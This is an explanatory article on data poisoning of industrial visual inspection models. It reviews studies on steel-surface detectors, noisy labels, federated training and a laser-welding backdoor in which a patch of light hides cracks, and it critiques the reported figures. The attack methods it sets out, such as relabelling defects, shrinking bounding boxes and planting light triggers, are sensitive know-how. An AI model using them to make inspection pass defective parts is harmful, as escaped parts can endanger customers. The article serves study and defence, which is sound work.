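# Data poisoning of industrial visual inspection datasets and its removal after deployment

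## How inspection models are trained and how bad data gets in

Industrial visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part is good or defective. Engineers used to write the rules by hand, such as a minimum width for a weld bead or a maximum size in pixels for a dark spot. Many factories now use an inspection model instead, an image model that learned to make this decision from example pictures. Its errors are escapes, where it passes a defective part, and false rejects, where it marks a good part as defective.

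An inspection model learns what a defect looks like from its training images, so changing those images or their labels can change which parts it passes. Data poisoning means changing training data in a way that makes the model behave wrongly. The term suggests an attacker, but a tired labeller's mistakes can produce much the same dataset. A factory can respond before training, by controlling, checking and cleaning the data (curation), or once the model is running on the line (post-deployment removal). In the second case, it can retrain the model on cleaned data or try unlearning, which alters the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain images.

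### Three kinds of inspection model

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, either "good" or "defective" or the name of a defect type. It learns from images that each have one label. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until its answers mostly match the labels, and wrong labels influence these adjustments just as correct ones do.

An object detector also locates the defect. It learns from boxes that people draw around each scratch or pore, and from the absence of boxes, because everything outside them counts as background. Deleting a box therefore trains the detector to treat that scratch as ordinary surface. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, point out that an attacker has more options against a detector than against a classifier (hiding an object, shifting its box, changing its label), and that defences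 built for classifiers do not automatically work on detectors.

An anomaly detector learns only from images of good parts. This suits factories, where defects are rare and a new line may not have produced any yet. The detector learns what good parts look like and scores each new part by how much it differs from them. One common design, the memory bank, stores features of good parts and measures the distance from a new part's features to the nearest stored ones. The factory then picks a threshold above which a part counts as defective. Although nobody has to label defects, somebody still has to confirm that the training parts are good. Unnoticed images of defective parts in the training set are called contamination, and they lead the detector to treat those defects as normal.

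An escape usually costs more than a false reject. After a false reject the factory still has the part, so it loses at most the part and a few minutes of someone's time. An escaped part goes into an assembly and then to a customer, and each step adds work to undo if the defect is found. *Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues, 2025) names aerospace, medical devices and cars as industries where a damaged component that passes as acceptable could cause life-threatening failures.

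Still, no plant can eliminate escapes by rejecting every doubtful part. Suppose a line makes 2,000 parts a day and 20 of them are defective. A model that misses 5% of defects ships one bad part a day. If it also rejects 2% of the good parts, the plant throws out about 40 of them, which costs more than shipping the one bad part if the parts are expensive enough. The plant also notices false rejects sooner, because they pile up in a bin beside the line by the end of the shift, while an escape may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Poisoned data that causes escapes can therefore affect inspections for a long time before anyone detects it.

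### From the camera to the training set

The first people who can change a picture of a stamped steel bracket are the operators and maintenance staff around the camera, who set the exposure, wipe the lens and position the part. A lamp knocked out of place, even by accident, alters every image from that shift.

The picture then goes to the inspection computer. A system integrator, the outside firm that installed the cameras and software, often built that computer and can still log in to maintain it. Plant IT staff copy the files to a server. Anyone along the way with write access can edit an image's pixels or delete it. In a simple set-up, the folder that holds an image determines its label, so moving the picture of the bracket from the "defective" folder to the "good" folder is enough to poison the dataset.

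Next, an engineer assembles a dataset, usually by merging exports from several weeks or several lines. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental errors at this step, including missing labels, misaligned event times and careless merging of archives. The paper used sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed rather than images, but these errors would be familiar in any plant. For the bracket, the equivalent of misaligned event times is a camera and a test bench whose counters differ by one part, so each verdict is attached to the neighbouring bracket.

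The images also have to be labelled, and the labeller may be an operator who knows the part well but has little time, or a contractor who has never handled the part and has thousands of images to get through. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work with machine learning, includes one account of sabotage at this stage. Employees of a partner company, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". The reply does not identify the industry, but the motive would be much the same in a factory where inspectors label images for a model that is about to replace them.

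Some of what goes into an inspection model comes from outside the factory. Engineers supplement scarce defect images with public datasets, which anyone who maintains or redistributes them could have altered. They also usually start from pretrained weights, the parameters of a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection, and fine-tune that model on their own images. In a survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) found that 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% used no third-party models. According to Abbasi and colleagues, tampered weights may leave no clear trace in the training data and can survive fine-tuning, so a factory could check every one of its own images and find nothing wrong.

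The last route for bad data is retraining after deployment, when the plant trains the model on inspection results from the line. A person often rechecks rejected parts and can correct false rejects, but usually nobody rechecks parts that passed. A defective part that passes inspection, called an escape, can therefore enter the next training set labeled "good". The next model is then more likely to pass the same defect, and its escapes can enter the following training set. This loop can occur without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it by getting only the first few defects through.

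Limits on who may write to the dataset, and a record of who changed what, would narrow most of these routes.

### Accident and intent

Fifty images of cracks in the "good" folder have the same effect on training whether a contractor misread them or put them there on purpose. In practice, though, accidental and deliberate errors tend to involve different images. Honest mistakes are most common on images that are hard to judge, such as those of faint scratches and borderline pores, while a saboteur can choose clear, dangerous cracks. Correcting the dataset may be enough after an accident, but a saboteur who still has access can corrupt it again.

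It is often hard to tell whether bad data came from an attack or an accident. One respondent to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described something "kind of like a poisoning attack". An over-represented family of malware had skewed a detection model until it performed worse than its predecessor, but the cause was a badly configured filter. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme for reporting AI security incidents in which reporters are asked to record the attacker's intent, because an event without an attacker is a different kind of failure.

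### Types of poisoning and how to measure them

Label poisoning changes a training image's class or marked defect area but not its pixels, while image poisoning changes the pixels themselves. Many backdoor attacks combine the two.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever the image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so an ordinary acceptance test will not reveal the backdoor. BadNets, the best-known early demonstration, put a small visible patch on a few training images and gave those images the attacker's label. According to a summary by Abbasi and colleagues, this attack could succeed almost every time while barely changing accuracy on ordinary images. On an inspection line, an attacker would want the model to learn "if the trigger is there, answer good", and the trigger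 could in principle be anything the camera can see.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of training images so that the model learns a false association, but every altered image still has its correct label. A reviewer who compares the images with their labels, which is the obvious way to check a dataset, therefore finds no mismatches.

Two numbers describe most experiments on poisoning:

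- poisoning rate = poisoned training images ÷ all training images
- attack success rate = targeted test images that get the attacker's answer ÷ all targeted test images

A backdoor attack targets images that contain the trigger, while label poisoning typically targets images of the class the attacker wants misread, such as cracks. If the attacker wants the model to output "good", the attack success rate is the escape rate among the targeted defects. This rate should be compared with a clean model's escape rate. If a clean model misses 4% of cracks, an attack success rate of 6% means the attack added only 2 percentage points.

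The poisoning rate causes confusion because it depends on the denominator. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 training images, 500 of which show defects, and someone relabels 50 of those 500 as "good". The poisoning rate is 0.5% of the whole dataset but 10% of the defects, and the model has only 450 correctly labelled defects left to learn from. If the factory trains an anomaly detector on the "good" folder, that folder now holds 9,550 images, of which about 0.52% are contaminated. If all 50 relabelled images show the same kind of crack, and the dataset has only 80 images of that crack, then most of the images of it are mislabelled.

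All these figures describe the same 50 images. The 0.5% seems negligible, and overall accuracy makes it seem so too. On a test set with the same mix of parts, a model that missed one defect in ten and made no other mistakes would still score 99.5%. For inspection, the share of the defect class is usually more informative.

The poisoned share of a dataset depends on whether the attacker adds new samples or alters existing ones. When Ozbek and colleagues added attack samples equal to 10% of their clean training pool, those samples made up 9.09% of the enlarged pool. When they altered 10% of the existing records instead, the pool stayed the same size and the poisoned share was 10%.

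### Training shared between factories

Federated learning lets several plants train a shared model without showing each other their images. A central server sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the changes to the weights, which the server averages to update the shared model, and the process repeats. Because the server never receives the images, nobody at the centre can check the labels, and one dishonest or careless site can spread its errors to all the others through the shared model.

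*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) describes a targeted attack on shared training, tested on industrial images that included steel-surface defects. The attack succeeded far more often than earlier attacks and reduced the shared model's accuracy on its main task by less than 9%.

Ahmmed and colleagues tested a defence against data poisoning in industrial 3D printing. Their data came from a machine that builds titanium-alloy parts with a laser and metal powder, and each sample consisted of six numerical features, not an image. They divided the samples among five simulated factories, which trained a shared model to distinguish normal operation from two faults, "no powder" and "no laser". At one factory, they relabelled 90% of the normal samples as "no powder". When the server averaged the model updates from all five factories, the shared model reached 35.07% accuracy. When the server grouped similar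 updates and excluded the factories whose updates differed from the rest, accuracy rose to 98.05%.

The jump looks like the effect of removing poison, and some of it probably is. But the server excluded two sites, and the second was honest, merely weak: its own model scored 50.33%. The poisoned site had been the weakest of all before the attack, at 45.27%. There is no run with all five sites and no attack, so the experiment cannot separate the damage done by the false labels from the damage done by two poor datasets. The three sites that remained had scored between 96.48% and 100% on their own, which means the "recovered" accuracy is about what they had before they shared anything. (The paper also reports a weighted F1-score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.80. That is too low to go with 98% accuracy on the same test data, so the two figures presumably come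 from different data.)

Changing "normal" labels to "no powder" teaches the model to raise false alarms, which a factory would notice fairly quickly. Inspection departments should worry more about the reverse change, which causes the model to miss defects, but this experiment did not test it.

### What practitioners report

Companies worried about poisoning before they had much experience of it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and asked which single attack on machine learning would affect them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, named by ten organisations, followed by model stealing, named by six. The interviewers suspected that the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had steered into abusive posts in 2016, contributed to the concern about poisoning. Only three organisations said they were securing their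 machine-learning systems at the time. The study is weak evidence about factories because ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations and the only manufacturer listed was a food processor.

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of 139 practitioners said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 24 descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning, and two of those (1.4% of the sample) were poisoning. One was the sabotage by labellers, and the other was a vague remark about systems retrained to give false outputs. Practitioners who thought poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data, while others doubted that anyone would bother. But keeping outsiders away from the data does not rule out poisoning, since the labellers in the one detailed case already had the data as part of their job.

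Most companies keep outsiders away from the finished dataset. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of participants said their training data was not accessible and 6.6% said it was public. But an inaccessible dataset can still contain data from public sources. Among participants with inaccessible data, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

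According to the same survey, 13 of 16 earlier academic papers on poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more. The dataset of 10,000 images contains 500 defects, so relabelling all of them as good would alter only 5% of it. Results from such papers are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a contractor's 50 wrong labels, and experiments that poison a small share of the data deserve more weight.

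Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported in 2025 that 26% of about 3,000 British and American security leaders said their organisations had suffered such an attack. The survey came from IO, a security and compliance company with a commercial interest in the subject. Its figure is hard to reconcile with the two cases among 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey, even allowing for the three years between them. Few of the 24 circumventions reported in 2022 turned out, once described, to be attacks on machine learning, so the 26% is better read as a measure of concern than as a count of attacks.

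Neither these surveys nor the overview of incident databases by Bieringer and colleagues reports an attack on a real factory's inspection images. The records available to them are incomplete. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted 32 AI security incidents across all industries. As of July 2026, the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared ranged from 31 entries to more than 16,600. Seven covered AI security, but six of those also included other kinds of incident, such as unethical uses of AI. Most of the nine relied on media articles rather than reports from the organisations affected.

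A manufacturer that found poisoned images would have little reason to tell the press. Early feedback on the reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues included the complaint that it asked for information companies might not want to share externally. A plant would also have to trace a missed defect back to a training image before it had anything to report. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that such attacks do not happen.

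## Steel surfaces: wrong labels compared with altered images

Because there are no public reports from factories, researchers poison a dataset themselves and test the model trained on it. For example, in *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the Finnish research centre VTT and the company PREDICT trained a popular object detector on images from industrial steel manufacturing. They tried to make it misjudge a defect's criticality (how serious it is), misjudge its size, or miss it altogether. They tested both label poisoning and image poisoning.

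Label poisoning could cause significant errors in size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data compromised. Image poisoning had little effect even when it covered more than half of the samples in a class. The researchers' summary of the results does not list missed defects among the serious errors, so the study is not evidence that wrong labels make a steel detector overlook defects.

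The label attack's 12% is a share of all the training data, but the image attack's "more than half" is a share of one class. In a dataset with six equally common defect types, half of one type is only about 8% of the whole, so the image attack could have altered fewer images than the label attack mislabeled. Wrong labels are probably still more dangerous, since the label attack did damage and the image attack did very little, but comparing 12% with 50% does not measure how much more.

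### How a wrong label acts on a detector

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the detector's predictions are from the labels. According to *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, this loss typically has two parts:

loss = class loss + box loss

A common class loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the detector gives to the labelled class. Suppose the detector correctly identifies a mark as a crack with 95% probability. If the label is "crack", the loss is about 0.05. If someone has changed the label to "harmless scale", and the detector gives that class the remaining 5%, the loss is about 3.0, nearly sixty times as large. The label is the only information about the correct class used in training, so training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss and moves the detector away from the correct answer.

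The box loss is likewise lowest when the predicted box coincides with the labelled box, regardless of where the scratch really ends. The two detectors in *Narrowing the Gap* (2022) use different versions of this loss. One is based on the differences between the coordinates of the two boxes. The other uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

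*Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) covers four kinds of label error in detection datasets: a wrong class, a badly placed box, a missing box and a bogus box around something else. The first three match the three aims of the steel experiment. Annotators easily leave boxes out when objects are small or crowded, as pores often are. (A bogus box would teach the detector to raise false alarms.)

### A scratch that measures short

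Suppose a plant rejects any part with a scratch longer than 10 mm, and its camera records 10 pixels per millimetre. A 12 mm scratch should get a box 120 pixels long. If the training boxes for such scratches are all 20% too short, the detector learns to predict 96 pixels, the software converts that to 9.6 mm, and the part passes. Any other part whose longest scratch is between 10 and 12.5 mm also passes. A 20 mm scratch is measured as 16 mm and still fails. The scratches that are wrongly passed are therefore all fairly close to the limit, and an inspector who spots one might attribute it to ordinary measurement error.

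The detector still finds the scratch and names it correctly. If only the length is wrong, the predicted box and the true box have an IoU of 0.80, well above the minimum of 0.5 that a common test rule requires. Average precision, the usual score for detectors, combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct under such a rule. This score can stay high while the plant ships scratches that it meant to reject.

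This can happen without an attacker. Scratches fade out at the ends, so a labeller who boxes only the dark middle part will consistently draw boxes that are too short.

Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) showed in *ShrinkBox*, using street images, that detectors learn shrunken boxes. They put a trigger on cars in a small portion of the training data and shrank the boxes around those cars. One detector then behaved normally unless the trigger was present, in which case its boxes were closer to the shrunken size than to the true size in 96% of the detections compared. A second model estimated distance from box size, and its average error rose from 1.67 m to 5.51 m on the poisoned examples because a smaller box implies a more distant car.

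Average precision barely changed, partly because Shahzad and colleagues scored the triggered images against labels that they had also shrunk. A factory could easily do the same by accident if it splits one labelled dataset into training and test images. If the labeller tends to draw boxes too short, both sets will contain short boxes, and the detector will score well for reproducing them. Comparing the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by someone else, or better, with gauge measurements of a few scratches, would expose the error.

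Looking through the training set might not reveal shrunken bounding boxes. The same researchers found them hard to notice even when they had lost 34% of their area. In tests on farm images, *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) found misplaced boxes harder to identify automatically than missing or spurious ones.

### Noisy labels that did little harm

Some inspection models cope with thousands of wrong labels, which is surprising if such labels directly teach a model the wrong answer. For *ISP-AD*, Krassnig and Gruber (2025) collected images of screen-printed decorative car parts from a factory floor and cut them into small patches. They trained a classifier to judge each patch good or defective, using up to about 100,000 patches labelled good, as many with synthetic defects, and a small number with real defects. Nobody had screened the good patches individually.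 When the researchers inspected 500 of them from one of their three imaging set-ups, they estimated that 2–5% contained overlooked defects, from borderline cases to obvious dust and fibres.

Krassnig and Gruber saw no significant effect of the wrong labels on training. With 172 real defects in the training data, the classifier missed 4 of 95 defective patches and wrongly rejected 3 of 1,470 good ones in a test set the researchers had screened by hand. That is a good result for a training set with perhaps several thousand wrong labels. But they did not train a second classifier on cleaned patches, so nobody knows whether it would have caught some of the four missed defects. They call for research on different proportions of noisy labels.

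Detectors can also tolerate some noise, so the difference between a classifier and a detector cannot be the full explanation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios*, built a collection of over a million industrial defect samples. When they added 5% random label noise to the training of their own model, its average precision fell by only 0.006. An older experiment on street images, *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019), deleted half of all the boxes at random, which marked those objects as background. Average precision fell from 0.629 to 0.518, a real but surprisingly small loss.

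Average precision, however, overstates how well a detector works in this situation. It depends on how the detector ranks its detections, and the ranking hardly changes if deleted boxes lower the detector's confidence in every object by a similar amount. But an inspection line uses a fixed confidence threshold. If the plant has set the threshold at 0.6, a detector whose confidence in real scratches has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 will miss most of them, whatever its average precision. Average precision would also not reflect most of the size errors in the scratch example. Some of the apparent tolerance may therefore come from the choice of measurement.

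### Random, directed and concentrated errors

These results could be reconciled with the steel study if the harmless errors were random and the harmful ones directed. Errors tend to cancel when a labeller draws some boxes too long and others too short, but not when every box is too short. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, tested this on outlines of brain tumours in MRI scans. Their models were robust or fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), likewise notes that an attacker who chooses strategically which labels to flip can do more harm than one who flips them at random.

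Still, this does not quite fit the screen-printing case. Its labelling errors were unplanned, but each marked a defect as "good" and so pushed the classifier towards escapes.

A better explanation is that those errors were heavily outnumbered. With equal numbers of good and synthetic defective patches, an error rate of 2–5% among the good ones means that 20 to 50 visible flaws were labelled "defective" for every one labelled "good". *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) compared neural networks with a simple method that labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. The vote goes wrong only where false labels are the most common among those images. The networks behaved in much the same way, resisting noise that was spread out and degrading when it was concentrated in one region of the data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that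 even false labels skewed towards particular classes did little harm, provided the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin.

The same reasoning applies to boxes. Suppose a fraction p of the scratches in a group have boxes 20% too short, and the detector can't distinguish them from the rest. It will predict one length for the whole group. If the box loss is the absolute difference in length, it is lowest at the majority length, so the short boxes don't change the prediction when p is below 50%. The same is true of a loss based on IoU when the short boxes lie inside the true ones. If the loss is the squared difference, it is lowest at the average length, which is too short by p × 20%.

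With p = 12%, a 12 mm scratch would measure 12 mm under the first two losses and about 11.7 mm under the third, so the plant would reject it in all three cases. But if the same number of short boxes covers nearly all the scratches of one type, a 12 mm scratch of that type will measure close to 9.6 mm under any of the three losses, and it will pass.

Random errors also harm real detectors. *Narrowing the Gap* found that random shifts in the edges of boxes noticeably reduced accuracy, although such shifts should cancel out. In the 2019 experiment on street images, randomly moving and resizing half the boxes did slightly more damage than deleting half of them. The arithmetic therefore only suggests why concentrated errors should be worse. If it is roughly right, the altered labels in the steel study were probably concentrated in particular defect types or changed the boxes drastically, because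 mild changes spread evenly over less than 12% of the data should not have produced large errors in size.

Methods for handling inaccurate boxes may not help against a consistent error. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) compares each prediction with the labelled box, an enlarged copy and a reduced copy, and uses whichever overlaps the prediction best, so small errors in a label affect training less. But if every labelled box is too short, an equally short prediction still matches its label perfectly, and training does not correct it towards the true length.

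A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train the same detector on the same steel images several times, always with the same number of wrong boxes and the same size of error. In one run all the wrong boxes would be too short, and in another half would be too short and half too long. They would do both runs twice, once with the errors confined to one defect type and once with them spread over all types. On independently measured test parts, they would report the average signed error in measured length and the escape rate near the rejection limit. If direction matters most, the mixed errors should do little harm even within one type. If concentration matters most, spreading out the short boxes should remove most of the damage. If neither makes much difference, the screen-printing classifier was probably little affected by wrong labels because it had so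 many patches, or because it never had to measure anything.

### Why altered images did less

An altered image of a scratch still trains the detector to find the scratch if its class and box are correct. Engineers routinely flip training images or change their brightness because the variety makes a model more reliable. A mild alteration by an attacker may have a similar effect. In the steel experiment, the detector could also still learn what the defect normally looks like from the rest of the images in its class.

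That is a plausible reason for the weak effect of image poisoning, but the finding covers only one detector, one material and the alterations the researchers tried. It is even weaker evidence about backdoors, because a backdoor only has to add one rule, while an alteration that appears only in training has to damage the detector's general ability to recognize scratches.

CEA-List (2026), a French research institute, reported such a test on an AI model that monitors structures for damage. An object placed on the structure made the poisoned model miss a real defect in over 80% of physical trials, and the digital version worked in over 90%. Triggers are not always easy to plant (researchers who used a patch to attack a detector of military vehicles had to poison a substantial portion of the data), but on a laser weld the trigger can be as ordinary as a patch of light. A plant that checked its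 labels but not its images because of the steel result would be taking a considerable risk.

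## Laser welding: a patch of light that hides cracks

A laser weld starts as a narrow line of molten metal that shrinks as it solidifies. If the surrounding sheet pulls on the seam while it is solidifying, the metal can tear and leave a solidification crack. *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems* (Huo, Schmies and colleagues, May 2025) describes a classifier trained to find these cracks in video of the weld. The researchers, from Free University Berlin and BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, then poisoned its training data so that it overlooked cracks when a patch of light appeared in the picture.

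### Making cracks on purpose

Cracks are rare in ordinary production, so the team induced them by stretching the steel during welding. A laser welded a 100 mm seam along a sheet of stainless steel 1 mm thick, moving at 1 metre a minute. After roughly the first 20 mm, a machine began stretching the sheet at right angles to the seam. It pulled at a set speed until the sheet reached a set maximum strain of between 2% and 3.5%, then held it there until the weld ended.

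Whether a weld cracked depended on how far and how fast the sheet was stretched. No sheet stretched by 2% cracked. At 2.5%, sheets stretched at 6% or 8% per second cracked, while those stretched at 2% or 4% per second did not.

A camera filmed each weld at 778 frames per second while another laser lit the scene. A video has nearly 4,000 frames, but a crack is visible in only about 200 of them, or about a quarter of a second.

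The classifier estimates the probability that each frame shows a crack and raises the alarm if it is above 50%. It has five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges, and two more layers that combine these patterns into a classification. The network is very small by current standards, but the frames are simple and there are only two possible answers. Without poisoning, it reached 99.26% accuracy.

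The training data came from 12 videos, ten of cracked welds and two of sound ones. The paper's percentages imply about 2,000 crack frames (200 from each cracked weld) and about 8,000 frames without a crack.

### Why light comes to mean "no crack"

In one version of the attack, the researchers took the crack frames from a single video, added a simulated patch of light, and changed the labels to "no crack". The training data then contained about 1,800 crack frames labeled "crack" and 200 frames with very similar cracks, plus the light, labeled "no crack". The model couldn't classify both groups correctly from the cracks alone, so training reduced the loss by making it treat the light as evidence for "no crack" strong enough to override the crack itself.

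These 200 wrong labels do so much harm because, unlike those in the screen-printing data, they are concentrated in one kind of image. Every crack frame with the patch of light on it is mislabelled.

The other version is a clean-label attack, in which the researchers added light to frames of sound welds and kept the correct label, "no crack". This alone did not produce a high attack success rate, probably because the model could already recognize a sound weld without the light. So they also changed the contrast of these frames, which made the normal features harder to learn, and the model relied more on the light. No training frame showed a crack and the light together, so the model had to generalize to that combination, which may be why this version needed so many more frames.

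The attack success rates in the table are for crack frames with the light added. The shares of all frames are based on an estimated total of 10,000 frames.

| Label on the lit frames | Poisoned share of one class | Poisoned share of all frames | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5% of crack frames | 1% | 58.3% | 99.1% |
| Wrong | 10% of crack frames | 2% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
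| Correct | 10% of no-crack frames | 8% | 62.9% | 98.4% |
| Correct | 30% of no-crack frames | 24% | 75.4% | 98.8% |
| Correct | 50% of no-crack frames | 40% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Correct | 70% of no-crack frames | 56% | 100% | 92.2% |

In a separate set of tests, Huo and colleagues reported a success rate of at most 94% for the wrong-label attack, also with 2% of all frames poisoned and about 99% clean accuracy. They don't explain the difference from 98.9% or report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. In the clean-label attack, a barely larger patch of light raised the success rate from 62% to 95%. That jump may be partly due to chance in a single training run, so differences of a few points between the two attacks mean little.

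For similar success, the clean-label attack needed about 4,000 altered frames and the wrong-label attack about 200, a difference much too large to be luck. An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore has to alter many more frames, and each version is exposed to a different kind of check. Anyone who opens a wrong-label frame can see a crack labelled "no crack", but has to open the right frame first. These frames make up 2% of the dataset, so a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. A sample of ten frames from the clean-label dataset would contain four altered ones on average, but a reviewer might well look at all four and see nothing wrong, because the labels are right and light on a weld is not unusual.

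### Why an accuracy test misses it

If no test frame contains the light, the model never applies the rule it learned, and a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal it. The attacks in the welding study barely changed accuracy on clean frames. Almost all of the study's success rates are multiples of 1/175, which suggests that the test set had 175 crack frames, about as many as one weld provides. The accuracy figures fit a total of about 2,470 frames. On that estimate, the wrong-label attack that reached 94% success caused about nine extra mistakes on clean frames, and the clean-label attack that reached 50% caused one.

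A few lit frames in the test set would hardly change this, because cracks are so rare there that a model that missed every one would still score 92.9%.

That figure casts doubt on the bottom row of the table. Huo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to 92.2% to the model relying on the light and no longer capturing what normal frames look like. But 92.2% is also close to the accuracy of a model that never reports a crack, with or without the light. Such a model would have a 100% attack success rate and no working backdoor. The share of cracks found on unlit frames would show which explanation is right. It is also a better acceptance test than accuracy, although it would not reveal the backdoors in the other rows.

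### A late alarm

For one weld, the paper shows the model's output frame by frame. After the wrong-label attack, the model raised the alarm at frame 1532 when there was no added light, and at frame 1654 when there was. The delay in time and in length of weld is:

- 122 frames ÷ 778 frames per second ≈ 0.16 seconds
- 0.16 seconds × 16.7 mm per second ≈ 2.6 mm

After the clean-label attack, the alarm came at frame 1653 instead of frame 1521, and the laser travelled about 2.8 mm in between. A crack is visible for only 200 frames, in which the laser travels about 4.3 mm, and more than half of that time had passed when the alarm came.

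The effect of the delay depends on how the plant uses the alarm. If the plant stops the laser or adjusts the process, 2.6 mm of weld passes before it responds. If it rejects any part that triggers even one alarm, it would still have rejected this part, because the alarm did eventually come. An attack success rate of 94% per frame therefore does not mean that 94% of defective parts would pass inspection.

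A single-alarm rule might be impractical, however. At 99.26% accuracy, the unpoisoned model misjudges about 30 of the 4,000 frames in a video. If even a few of those mistakes are false alarms on sound welds, the plant will scrap a lot of good parts. The plant could instead require a run of alarms before rejecting a part. But the attack's 94% success rate leaves only about ten of 175 crack frames correctly identified, so a rule requiring 20 alarms in a row, for example, would let the cracked part through.

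### Stray light with no attacker present

Most backdoor attacks require someone to poison the data and later put the trigger in front of the camera. Huo and colleagues chose light as the trigger because it is common around welding, where an external lamp can accidentally shine on the sheet or into the camera. Once the model has learned to respond to the light, an inspection lamp left on after maintenance could activate the backdoor, even if the person who poisoned the data had left the company a year earlier.

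An accidental trigger would also be easy to misdiagnose. An engineer who finds that the system misses cracks under a lamp will probably conclude that glare obscured the image and move the lamp. Detection then recovers and the engineer stops investigating, although the backdoor is still in the model.

The poisoning could conceivably be accidental too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a multi-year American intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires by learning a false shortcut from data nobody has tampered with, such as associating cows with grass. The welding dataset was vulnerable to this because all its no-crack frames came from two videos. If a lamp had happened to shine on the sheet throughout one of them, half the no-crack frames would have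 shown the light, the same share as in the successful clean-label attack. The effect would probably have been weaker, since light without the change in contrast did not work well for the welding researchers.

A plant can guard against both by filming cracked and sound welds with stray light on them and labelling them correctly. Training on these frames teaches the model to ignore stray light, and testing on frames held back from training shows whether the light hides cracks. This only works for triggers that somebody has thought of, but lamps and reflections are easy ones to start with.

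Huo (2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the welding attack, proposes NT-ML, a more general defence that removes backdoors. The paper *NT-ML* (2025) reports that the method defended well against six attacks on benchmark datasets, which are quite different from weld images.

### Would real light do the same?

Huo and colleagues added the light by computer, both in training and in testing. The simulated light turns some pixels pure white, and no model can detect a crack there. Some of the measured success may therefore come from glare rather than from the poisoning. The paper doesn't report the control that would separate the two, a run of the unpoisoned model on crack frames with the light added. The attack worked best with the light in the middle of the frame. Towards the corners, the wrong-label attack succeeded only 46% to 67% of the time, which is consistent with glare covering the seam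 when the light is central.

Glare can't explain the whole success rate, though. Doubling the number of mislabeled frames raised it from 58% to 99%. If the light was the same in both cases, the poisoning caused at least that 41-point increase.

Better evidence on real light comes from traffic signs. For *LASERGUIDER* (2024), presented at a conference in June 2025, Xu, Chen and colleagues poisoned 5% of a whole training set with simulated laser spots, then tested the model on 676 photographs of signs with real laser spots. When the simulation used a first guess at how the spots should look, the model gave the attacker's label to fewer than 40% of the photographs. After the researchers tuned the simulation, that rose to 90% to 95%, while clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 96.8%. The unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label to none of the photographs.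 Simulated light can therefore plant a backdoor that real light triggers, but a success rate measured only in simulation may greatly overstate what an attacker would achieve with real light without that tuning.

Whether a physical trigger works also depends on its surroundings. In *FRBAT* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues used a fluorescent marking that appears only under an ultraviolet lamp. At night it worked in at least 90% of trials from 3 metres away. In daylight the marking was not clearly visible at that distance, and the researchers recorded no result. Abbasi and colleagues note that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Some attacks are designed to reduce this sensitivity. *DETOUR* uses an ordinary mug as the trigger, which the model learns from several views so that it still works at different sizes, positions and angles. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports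 that its success rate fell by only 5% at extreme angles and longer distances.

Nearly all of this work concerns roads and other open scenes, where the camera or the target moves and the weather changes. An inspection station fixes the camera, the distance and the main lighting so that every picture looks alike, which removes most of the variation that makes physical triggers fail. But a welding camera that relies on laser light of one wavelength can have a filter that blocks nearly everything else, so an ordinary lamp might barely register. Huo and colleagues mention no such filter. An afternoon of tests with a real lamp and a real weld would show whether the trigger works.

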